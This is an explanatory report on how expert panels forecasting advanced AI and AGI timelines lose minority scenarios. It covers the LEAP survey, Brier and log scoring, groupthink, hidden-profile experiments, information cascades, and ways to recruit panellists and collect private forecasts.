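# Keeping Minority Scenarios in Group Forecasts about Advanced AI

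## What a group forecast about advanced AI is, and how a minority scenario disappears from it

A group forecast is a set of probabilities, with reasons, produced by several people. It usually reaches readers as a single figure. Research organisations now ask panels of experts and skilled forecasters when AI will match people at most mental work, how fast it will improve after that, and how much harm it may do. Many of these questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most of what a human mind can do.

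Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), begun in 2025, repeatedly surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert, with half of the answers above and half below, gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because the median year assumes that panellists reach this agreement, someone who accepts both the 80% and the 2050 median gives AGI by 2050 a 40% chance, not 50%.

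Several prominent researchers expect something much sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives "minimal AGI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*. On 27 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a debate between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed AI scenarios. They debated an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until systems surpass every human expert. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's probability for this before 2029 as about 20% and Kokotajlo's as above 50%, though Erdil said "10-20%" over three years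 in the recording. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

These people are not all forecasting the same thing. According to The Decoder, Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and expects full AGI three to six years after it. LEAP sets a far higher bar. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Legg's 50% and LEAP's 2050 could therefore both be sound. Wording alone can move a date by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation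 of labour.

Different definitions explain only part of the spread, though. Sarma and colleagues note that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Erdil and Kokotajlo were discussing the same event, yet Kokotajlo's probability was more than twice Erdil's.

### Scenarios and how questions resolve

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. A scenario is a description of a course of events, which can also be assigned a probability. In LEAP's "rapid" progress scenario, for example, AI by 2030 writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days and weeks. A minority scenario is one that few panel members think likely, or that gets negligible weight in the group's summary figure.

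Resolution means deciding how a question came out, under rules fixed beforehand. Some questions about AI are easy to resolve because a published number will settle them. LEAP, for example, asked for the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 on a benchmark run by the evaluation group METR. Experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

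The AGI question resolves by a vote of panellists, so it is partly a forecast of future opinion. The question about the rapid-progress scenario also depends on panellists' future votes, and this caused confusion. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert gave the scenario a 23% chance. But the survey had asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be slow could still answer 25% for the rapid scenario if they expect a quarter of the panel to choose it.

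### Calibration, sharpness and scores

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster says 20% on fifty questions, about ten of those events should occur.

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful. Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve "yes". Anna says 30% every time. Omar says 60% on 40 of the questions, and 24 of those events happen; he says 10% on the other 60, and 6 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Anna's forecasts don't help distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Omar's forecasts are sharper, meaning they are further from the overall frequency and closer to 0% or 100%. Sharpness is useful only if the forecasts are also calibrated, since anyone can make sharp forecasts by saying 0% and 100% at random.

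Scoring rules reward both qualities at once. The two in common use are the Brier score and the log score. Write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. With both scores written as penalties, so that lower is better:

- Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²
- Log score = −ln *p* if the event happens, −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Anna's average Brier score is 0.21 and Omar's is 0.15.

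In 2025 the LEAP panel gave probabilities that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven celebrated problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to figures that Sarma and colleagues cite. If the question resolves "yes", an expert at 81% has a Brier score of (0.81 − 1)² = 0.036 and a log score of −ln 0.81 = 0.21. An expert at 30% has scores of 0.49 and 1.20. The second expert scores much worse on both, but one event can't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30% should still happen three times in ten.

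Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and states *p* has an expected penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected penalty is smallest when *p* = *q*.

The choice between the Brier and log rules matters for minority scenarios because the two rules treat unlikely outcomes very differently. If one panel gives a scenario 1%, another gives it 0.1%, and the scenario happens, their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A panel that had rounded the scenario down to zero would have a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score.

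### Three points at which a scenario is lost

In a hypothetical panel of ten, eight members privately think there is a 2% chance that AI will take over all AI research before 2029. The other two think the chance is 50% and can explain why.

The scenario may never come up, perhaps because the two expect to look foolish, because the organisers' questions leave no room for it, or because the organisers never invited them. The group then publishes its forecast without a probability for the scenario, and nobody outside can tell whether the panel rejected the idea or never discussed it.

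The two may also speak up, then lower their forecast to 5% after hearing eight colleagues say 2%. The lower number is better if a colleague pointed out a bottleneck they had overlooked, but the panel loses information if they moved because they were outnumbered. The final probabilities are the same in both cases, and only a record of the reasons can show which happened.

Even when every member gives a view and nobody backs down, the summary can still hide the minority scenario. The median of the ten answers is 2%, the same as if all ten members had said 2%. The mean is 11.6%, a probability that no member holds. The disagreement does raise the mean, but it would be the same if all ten had said 11.6%.

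LEAP's range of AGI dates, from 2039 to 2065, describes the median expert's own uncertainty, not the differences between experts. A small group of panellists could expect AGI in 2028 and barely change any of the three published years. Leaving out their view matters because the institute set up the panel to map the full spectrum of views among experts and the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

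Sarma and colleagues advise readers to look for the models of technological change behind the forecasts before averaging them. Some forecasters expect present methods, given more computing power, to produce AGI by the early 2030s. Others think AGI needs new ideas and may not come until the 2050s or later. A date halfway between these might seem likely to neither camp, and a government that planned for it would be poorly prepared if either camp was right.

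### Two tests for a method

This report evaluates each method for running a panel, from choosing its members to publishing its results, on the same two criteria. The first is whether a minority scenario reaches the panel's final report with its probability and reasons. The second is whether the stated probabilities remain calibrated.

A group can keep a scenario in view without raising its probability. The imaginary panel would pass the first test if it reported the group's figure of 2%, stated that two of its ten members put the probability at 50%, and set out their argument and the majority's reply. Readers could then weigh the argument or watch for evidence that bears on it. Defence planners already work this way. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a crisis over Taiwan, which calls for comprehensive planning even if planners think it unlikely.

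A panel can also pass the first test by failing the second. Suppose that, to avoid missing anything, organisers encourage members to give every vivid story a probability of at least 10%. Every story then stays in the forecast, but if only one in a hundred comes about, the probabilities are at least ten times too high, and the scenario that deserved attention is hard to pick out from the rest. Pressure towards the middle causes the opposite error by reducing the probabilities of real possibilities to zero. Making a group gloomier or more tolerant of odd ideas does not by itself improve its forecasts.

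### Why AI is a hard case

Checking calibration requires many resolved questions, and there are few on advanced AI. LEAP's main AGI question runs to 2100. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it, as Sarma and colleagues observe. There are also no close precedents from which to take a base rate (how often similar events have happened). In one small collection of older predictions, forecasters tended to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the forecast. LEAP's median of 2050 is 24 years away and so fits this pattern, which is a reason for some caution but doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

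Skill at short-term forecasting also may not carry over to long-term questions about AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved soon and resembled many past events. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did over the 18 months to October 2026. This is a reason not to defer to them automatically on AI, but it doesn't show that the experts are right about catastrophe or about 2050, since someone can predict the next year's benchmarks well and still misjudge their consequences. Argument has not closed the gap between the two groups so far. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists remained far apart on AI risk after months of structured discussion.

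For the gravest scenarios, the evidence may come too late to be of use, a problem Irving (2026) describes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, believes there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. Nobody would be left to score that forecast if it came true, and if people survived, that one outcome would be weak evidence against a 50% probability. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development. His forecast has a near date, but it also concerns a single event.

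Most of the evidence on whether a method keeps a panel calibrated therefore has to come from short-range questions about AI, geopolitical tournaments, and laboratory groups working on problems with known answers. Panel members can reasonably disagree about how far these results apply to a question about 2050.

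## Why groups agree too early

Premature consensus is agreement reached before a group's members have shared and weighed their information and arguments. In the imaginary panel of ten, it happens when the two members who said 50% drop to 5% because the other eight said 2%, and nobody has asked the two what they know. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have proposed several explanations, and the most famous, groupthink, has some of the weakest evidence.

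### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis first presented his theory of groupthink in 1971 to explain how capable advisers came to support disastrous policies. He argued that a close-knit group under stress wants agreement so badly that its members stop examining the plan they favour. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews the cases and experiments behind the theory. Janis began with four American failures: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences, the escalation of the Korean War, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation in Vietnam. He compared them with two decisions he admired, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and later added the Watergate cover-up.

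In his final list, Irving Janis named seven causes of groupthink: the group is cohesive, cut off from outsiders, similar in outlook, under threat and low in self-esteem; its leader pushes a preferred answer; and it has no methodical way of deciding. The group then shows eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, stereotype opponents, pressure dissenters, censor themselves and mistake silence for unanimity, and self-appointed "mindguards" keep unwelcome information out.

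Janis mostly started from fiascos and looked for what had gone wrong in how the group made its decision. That method can't show how often groups with the same features decide well. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and his colleagues compared ten historical cases with ideal profiles of good and bad group processes. They agreed with Janis about all seven of his cases. But they found that the pressure for agreement was strongly linked to faults in the group's structure and procedures, and only weakly linked to cohesion, which Janis thought was the most important cause.

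Across the eleven laboratory studies that Esser reviewed, cohesion had little effect, and in one experiment the members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more. Directive leaders had a more consistent effect. Their groups generally mentioned fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions. In one experiment, groups also made poorer decisions when the rules required unanimity than when a majority was enough.

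Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical tests in 25 years. Hardly any produced the full pattern Janis described, and few found worse decisions. Turner and Pratkanis cite three experiments in which leadership and cohesion did not harm performance. This evidence against Janis is weaker than it seems, because Esser's summary lists no measure of decision quality for any of the three.

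Clark McCauley, reanalysing Janis's cases in 1989, separated compliance, in which people agree in public but keep their doubts, from internalisation, in which they come to believe what the group believes. He saw compliance in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions and internalisation in the others. The distinction is useful to anyone running a panel because a secret ballot would expose the doubts of members who had complied, but would reveal none in a group whose members had convinced themselves.

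A panel can agree too early if its chair announces a forecast early or if a rule requires everyone to agree. Friendship among panel members probably doesn't have this effect.

### Hidden profiles

Much better evidence exists for a plainer failure, in which a group never uses what only one member knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three fictional candidates, each with 16 attributes. Candidate A had the best record. In some groups every member read everything. In others, the researchers divided A's good points among the members and let everyone see all of B's:

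| Candidate | Full record (positive / neutral / negative) | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 4 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 4 |
| B | 4 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 5 / 1 |
| C | 4 / 8 / 4 | 1 / 8 / 1 |

Researchers call this a hidden profile, meaning that a group can identify the best option only by combining what its members know. Together, the four students still had every item, and the researchers had warned them that the others might have different information. If each had mentioned two good points about A, the group would have had all eight.

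With full information, 83% of 18 groups chose A. With divided information, 18% of 38 groups did, counting a variant in which half of each group leaned towards C. In the groups that the researchers had tilted towards B, discussion strengthened the error, raising private support for B from 61% to 75%. The seven groups that chose A despite the divided information each had at least two members who preferred it from the start.

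Groups agree too early partly because information that everyone has is more likely to come up than information that only one member has. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of remembering and mentioning any item they have read. An item that only one member has read comes up 30% of the time. An item that everyone has read comes up 76% of the time in a panel of four (1 − 0.7⁴) and 97% of the time in a panel of ten. Inviting more people therefore does little to bring out a fact that only one of them knows.

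Memory adds a further bias. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, repeated the experiment and paid students for picking the best candidate. Groups working from memory still did worse than guessing, whereas groups that could bring their notes nearly always chose correctly. In a shorter version, members remembered enough to solve just over 75% of the problems but solved only 35%. Lightle and colleagues attribute most of the gap to misremembered facts, because other members can correct a mistake about a fact everyone has read but not about one that only one person has read.

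People also judge evidence by whether it suits the view they already hold. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants the record of a discussion in which every fact had come out, but the participants still hardly ever found the best option. Hearing colleagues' preferences makes people even less likely to find it. In *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 61% of people solved the problem when they didn't know the others' preferences, compared with 28% when they did. In face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if members exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% if they exchanged preferences first.

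Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson and colleagues report that decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with information coverage (the extent to which members brought out what only they knew) and 0.25 with discussion focus (the extent to which the talk concentrated on such information). Squaring these correlations shows that coverage accounts for about 31% of the variation in quality and focus for about 6%. For an organiser, getting members to share every private fact once seems to matter more than how long the panel discusses those facts.

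Professionals behave similarly. *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998) found that teams of three physicians discussing hypothetical cases were more likely to bring up information that all three had than information only one had, and that they brought up the shared information earlier.

In these experiments, the researchers make the scattered facts the decisive ones, whereas in a real panel a fact that only one member knows may be wrong or trivial. The failure rates therefore show only how badly free discussion works when the decisive evidence is scattered among members, not how often forecasting panels go wrong. Such scattering is plausible in AI forecasting, where one panellist may know about chip supply, another may have seen unpublished results and a third may study how firms adopt software.

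### Cascades and reputational herding

Groups can lose information without any discussion at all, if members answer in turn and hear the earlier answers. Suppose the question is whether AI will take over most AI research by 2030, and the true answer, which nobody yet knows, is yes. Every forecaster starts at 50% and has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time. Each says only "likely" or "unlikely". The first two are unlucky:

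| Forecaster | Own evidence points to | Probability of "yes", given own evidence and earlier answers | Public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 30% | unlikely |
| 2 | no | 16% | unlikely |
| 3 | yes | 30% | unlikely |
| 4 | yes | 30% | unlikely |

Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of "yes" by 7/3 or 3/7. The first two answers bring the odds down to 9 to 49, and the third forecaster's own evidence for "yes" raises them only to 3 to 7. She would have said "unlikely" whatever her evidence was, so the fourth forecaster learns nothing from her answer, and he and everyone after him are in the same position she was. Even if the last eight members all have evidence for "yes", all ten members of the panel say "unlikely", although the combined evidence puts the probability of "yes" above 99%.

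Economists call this an information cascade. Each forecaster reasons correctly from what they can see. If forecasters left at exactly 50% go with their own evidence, a long sequence of forecasts settles on the wrong answer in 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, of cases. A majority vote of 25 people who answered independently would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Lightle and colleagues cite experiments by Anderson and Holt (1997) in which a sizeable minority of sequences with real people went wrong in this way. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a financial bubble, in which a trader reasonably infers that other buyers must know something.

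The trap depends on coarse answers. If the forecasters state exact probabilities, the others can see that the third one's 30% is higher than the second one's 16% and infer that she has evidence for "yes". The fourth can then go to 50% and the fifth to 70%. Asking for numbers therefore helps panels avoid the trap, but it helps less when members round to "about 20%" or can't tell how much a colleague's evidence is worth.

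In reputational herding, a forecaster states something other than what they believe. Suppose a forecaster would lose 10 units of reputation by being wrong alone, 2 by being wrong along with everyone else, and none by being right. The others have all said "unlikely". A forecaster who believes the probability of "yes" is *q* expects to lose 10(1 − *q*) by saying "likely" and 2*q* by saying "unlikely". Saying "likely" has the smaller expected loss only if *q* is above 10/12, or about 83%, so a forecaster who privately thinks the event has a 75% chance will still say "unlikely". Asking for exact numbers won't help, since people can move a number toward the group's view as easily as they can change a word.

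Incentives can also push forecasters away from agreement. Someone who wants to be known for a bold call may exaggerate a minority view, which also distorts the forecast.

### When seeing other people's estimates helps

Influence among panellists can destroy information, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Teams in the Good Judgment Project, for instance, forecast better than people working alone, so keeping panellists apart is not a clear remedy.

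Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, factual questions such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw the average of the group's estimates, some saw every individual estimate, and some saw nothing. Students who saw the others' answers gave increasingly similar estimates and became more confident, but the group's collective estimate didn't become reliably more accurate.

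Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) had a more encouraging result with more than 1,300 people online, in networks of 40. Participants made an estimate, saw the average of their contacts' estimates, and revised. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* reports that in decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, both individual estimates and the group mean became more accurate. According to *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, groups in centralised networks, where one person had far more influence than the rest, were more likely to become less accurate.

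A small example shows how both results are possible. The true value is 100 and three people guess 100, 120 and 170, so the group's mean is 130.

- If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the guesses become 115, 125 and 150. The spread has shrunk and the mean is still 130.
- If the accurate person stays put and the other two move, the guesses become 100, 125 and 150, and the mean improves to 125.
- If everyone can see only the person who said 170, and the other two move halfway towards that guess, the mean rises to 150.

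Becker and his colleagues explained the improvement they found by the second pattern, in which people with better estimates revised less. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) derives the same condition mathematically. Influence improves the crowd's answer when more accurate people carry more weight and worsens it when they carry less.

The Zurich groups were not centralised, since students in the full-information condition all saw one another's estimates. They were also smaller than the groups in Becker's study, went through more rounds and answered questions on which guesses can vary by orders of magnitude. Lorenz and his colleagues therefore judged the crowd by a geometric mean, which gives less weight to huge guesses, whereas Becker's team used the ordinary mean. The starting guesses seem to matter too. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022),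 in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of a network's centralisation depends on how the first estimates are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a model based on the Zurich experiment, in which the net effect of social influence likewise depends on the group's initial diversity and its initial distance from the truth.

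An AI panel can draw only limited lessons from Becker's result, for two reasons. First, someone who knows roughly how many sweets fit in a jar has reason to hold firm, but nobody has shown that the AGI forecasters who change their answers least are the most accurate. The same doubt applies to opinion change in Delphi surveys, in which anonymous experts revise their answers after seeing a summary of the others'. Second, a panel's mean can become more accurate while its spread narrows, as in the second case of the example, so the two members' 50% forecasts could disappear from the results.

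### Sparse communication and rival hypotheses

Research communities face the same problem over years instead of minutes. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled it in papers published in 2007 and 2010. In the simpler version, scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. In each round, every scientist uses the method they think is better, shares the results with their contacts, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. If everyone comes to think the new method is worse, the community abandons it for good, because nobody tries it again and no further evidence arrives.

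A group can easily give up on a method that works. Suppose the old method succeeds half the time and the new one 55% of the time. The new method still has a 26% chance of succeeding four times or fewer in ten trials. If every scientist hears from every other, an unlucky run of results discourages all of them at once. If they are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, someone further round the ring will probably keep testing the new method. In Zollman's simulations, the ring settled on the better method more often than the fully connected group, but took longer.

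His historical example is the stomach ulcer. Some doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused ulcers, but a large study in 1954 found none living in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the model with a wider range of settings and found that sparse communication helps only on hard problems, where there are few scientists, few trials in each round, and a small difference between the methods. On easier problems, the fully connected group was about as reliable and much faster. Zollman had found that sparse communication hurts when scientists begin with stubborn beliefs, because the community then stays divided for too long. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* mentions a laboratory experiment in which dense networks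 helped groups solve a complex problem at first, but good solutions then spread so fast that people explored fewer alternatives.

AI forecasting looks like a hard problem in this sense, since panels are small and the evidence is ambiguous. But the analogy is imperfect, because evidence about the new method stops once Zollman's scientists give up on it, while news about AI progress keeps arriving whatever a panel believes. A panel that drops a scenario stops working out its details and deciding which news would count for or against it. That is a reason to let a few people develop a minority scenario separately for a while, but not to keep them apart indefinitely. People who arrive with strong convictions, as many do on AI risk, may need more contact with each other.

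### Signs that a consensus came too soon

A narrow spread of answers is not evidence that a panel has reasoned well. After people see each other's estimates, their answers cluster around the most common values, and *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that this clustering can look like agreement even when the answers are far from the truth. To distinguish it from well-reasoned agreement, an organiser needs each member's private forecast and reasons from before the discussion, a record of what people said, and a second private forecast afterwards.

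- Did the facts that only one member had listed come up? If most of them never appear in the record, the panel has agreed without using what it knew. This check has the best evidence behind it, given the 0.56 correlation in the hidden-profile studies.
- What happened just before people changed their numbers? Agreement earned by evidence tends to follow a new fact, a corrected error or an argument that members can repeat in their own words. Movement that begins as soon as the panel's average appears on the screen, before anyone has given a reason, suggests influence.
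- Do the final private forecasts match what people said in the meeting? A gap is a sign of compliance. A match is only mildly reassuring, since people may have internalised the majority's view.
- Does the starting majority always win? In Stasser and Titus's experiment, the candidate with the most initial support won in 43 of the 47 groups that had a clear favourite. Majorities are often right, so one such result means little, but a panel whose minority never prevails on any of thirty questions is probably counting heads.
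- Has confidence risen although nothing new came to light? The students in Zurich showed this pattern.
- If members spoke in turn, do the later answers track the first one or two? An organiser who varies the order between questions can check.

A more demanding test is to split the panel into separate groups, give each the same written evidence, and compare their conclusions. If the groups reach similar figures for similar reasons, they probably got there from the evidence, unless all the members started with the same blind spot. If two groups each settle firmly on very different figures, such as 2% and 20%, the members of each group have mostly been following each other.

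## Choosing the panel, the first forecasts and the incentives

Discussion cannot bring out a view that nobody on the panel holds, or one that a member moderated before submitting a forecast. Organisers influence both problems before the panel first meets, through whom they choose, how they collect the first forecasts and what they pay for.

### Recruiting for difference of view

The obvious way to get a varied panel is to invite people from several professions. LEAP's organisers did this by drawing up lists of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers from citation counts, conference papers, model credits and think-tank staff pages. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports forecasts from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

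The professions held much the same views, so knowing a panellist's profession was almost no help in predicting their forecasts. The institute compared each pair of the four expert groups on 68 forecasts about AI progress, 408 comparisons in all, and found a statistically significant difference in 32. Chance alone would produce about 20, and many of the forecasts cover the same question at different dates, so the excess is little evidence of real differences. With only 68 to 119 people in each group, the tests could have missed modest differences. Individual experts still disagreed a great deal. Differences between them made up 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest.

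Superforecasters stood out more, expecting less progress than the experts in 26% of the forecasts and more in only 4%. The median superforecaster thought autonomous vehicles would provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert said 20%. But the superforecasters' track record doesn't show who is right about unlikely scenarios. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that superforecasters earned that record on questions about events the organisers judged 10% to 90% likely, and that nobody had tested whether the same selection and training would produce teams that could forecast rarer risks.

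An organiser who wants a range of views has to ask applicants for theirs. When they sign up, applicants can give two or three rough numbers, such as a median year for AGI and the chance that AI takes over AI research before 2029, with a sentence on their main reason. The organiser then fills places from across the range. The reasons matter because two people may both say 2050 when one thinks present methods will fail and the other expects governments to slow development. A minority view should get at least two places, since when Stasser and Titus gave groups a hidden profile, no lone supporter of the best candidate won a group over.

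Referrals can widen or narrow a panel, depending on whom people are asked to name. People asked to suggest good forecasters will tend to name their friends. LEAP instead asked invited experts to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, and its referrals added 172 invitees.

Organisers have less control over who accepts. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI catastrophe, made up 14% of LEAP's invitees but 28% of its respondents. The institute applied this label broadly, including to anyone working on AI safety. Staff at top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. Of the 1,640 people on the industry lists, 57 (3.5%) took part, compared with 11% of those on the policy lists.

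The institute reweighted the answers to match the invited population, and its main results barely changed. This is more reassuring about the medians than about minority scenarios, because weighting can make the lab employees who answered count for more but can't supply the views of those who didn't. Several panellists also skipped questions because they had inside information, so some of the people with the most useful private information gave no forecast where it mattered.

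Recruiting panellists by their views can distort the group's forecast. Suppose the whole field is split like the imaginary panel of ten, with 80% giving a scenario a 2% chance and 20% giving it a 50% chance. If an organiser invites equal numbers from each side, the panel's mean is 26% instead of 11.6%, even though nobody has any new evidence. The organiser can still over-recruit the minority for its arguments, then correct the distortion by weighting the forecasts to match the field's proportions. This only works if the organiser knows those proportions, and for AI forecasting there is no agreed list of who belongs to the field.

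### What diversity does for the average

The social scientist Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem shows exactly how much a spread of estimates helps a group's average. If *n* people give estimates *xᵢ* with mean *m*, and the true value turns out to be *t*, then:

(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − *t*)² − average of (*xᵢ* − *m*)²

The squared error of the mean equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Each person's error can be written as (*xᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*), where *xᵢ* is their estimate, *m* is the group mean and *t* is the true value. Its square is (*xᵢ* − *m*)² + 2(*xᵢ* − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)². The middle term averages to zero over the group because the differences from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives the theorem.

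Suppose three forecasters expect a milestone in 2030, 2036 and 2054, and it arrives in 2034. Their errors are 4, 2 and 20 years, so the average squared error is (16 + 4 + 400)/3 = 140. Their mean is 2040, and the estimates lie 10, 4 and 14 years from it, so the variance is (100 + 16 + 196)/3 = 104. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 140 − 104 = 36, which is the squared error of the mean, since 2040 is six years after 2034.

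It is tempting to conclude that a more varied panel must be more accurate. But a new member changes both terms on the right-hand side, as these possible fourth members show:

| Fourth estimate | Mean | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2040 | 140 | 104 | 36 |
| 2028 | 2037 | 114 | 105 | 9 |
| 2036 | 2039 | 106 | 81 | 25 |
| 2072 | 2048 | 466 | 270 | 196 |

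Adding the forecaster who says 2072 increases diversity by far the most but makes the group's answer much worse, while adding the one who says 2036 reduces diversity and still improves the answer. A newcomer improves the answer by pulling the mean towards the truth, and nobody knows who will do that when the invitations go out. The theorem is an identity that holds after the event, so an organiser can't use it to decide whom to invite.

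The theorem also applies to probabilities and the Brier score, so it can be used to work out when including a minority improves the average. In the panel of ten, the eight who say 2% would score 0.0004 on their own if the scenario doesn't happen and 0.960 if it does. Adding the two who say 50% raises the mean forecast to 11.6% and changes those scores to 0.013 and 0.781. The full panel has the better expected score if the true probability is above 6.8%, the midpoint between 2% and 11.6%. Below that, the two make the average worse, but they may still be worth inviting for their arguments, provided the report shows their forecasts separately.

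### Collecting the first forecasts in private

Once members have seen each other's numbers, an organiser can't recover what they would have said alone. A procedure that protects the first forecasts might run as follows:

1. Everyone gets the same question, background evidence and resolution rules, but nobody else's forecast. That includes the chair's view and the median from any earlier survey.
2. Each member writes down a probability based on their own reading of the evidence. They add the best reasons for a higher and a lower figure, and any fact that they suspect others don't know.
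3. Separately, each member writes down the probability they would bet on after allowing for the fact that other informed people disagree.
4. The organiser files the answers under a code name that stays the same in later rounds, so that the record shows who changed and when, but other members can't tell whose forecast they are reading.
5. Nobody sees any answers until the deadline has passed.

People often leave out the third step or merge it with the second. Suppose a member's own reading of the evidence points to 50%, but she knows that most of her colleagues say about 2%, so she might bet at 15%. Both numbers are honest, and 15% may well be the better guide for her own decisions. But if she reports only the 15%, her colleagues see less than a third of the probability she drew from the evidence. They may then discount it again, not knowing that she has already adjusted it for their views.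 If several members do this, the group counts the majority's opinion more than once and discounts the minority's evidence before anyone has examined it.

Explaining a forecast in writing takes effort, and some panels get fuller explanations than others. LEAP's experts wrote an average of 92 words per forecast. A quarter of their explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with nearly half of the superforecasters'. LEAP gives prizes for the best explanations and keeps the marking criteria secret so that forecasters can't tailor their answers to them.

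In a small field, colleagues may recognise a panellist by a favourite argument, even under a code name. Code names reduce the fear of looking foolish, but they also keep people from getting public credit for a bold forecast that comes true.

### Paying for honest forecasts

The simplest way to reward honest forecasts is to pay each member according to their own score under a proper scoring rule. For instance, an organiser might pay $100 × (1 − Brier score) per question. A member who believes *q* and states *p* then loses $100 × (*p* − *q*)² on average. Someone who believes 50% but says 5% to fit in loses about $20. Someone who believes 5% but says 0% loses only 25 cents, which is unlikely to outweigh even slight embarrassment. Payments based on the Brier score therefore give members little reason to report small probabilities accurately, so panels have to rely more on privacy.

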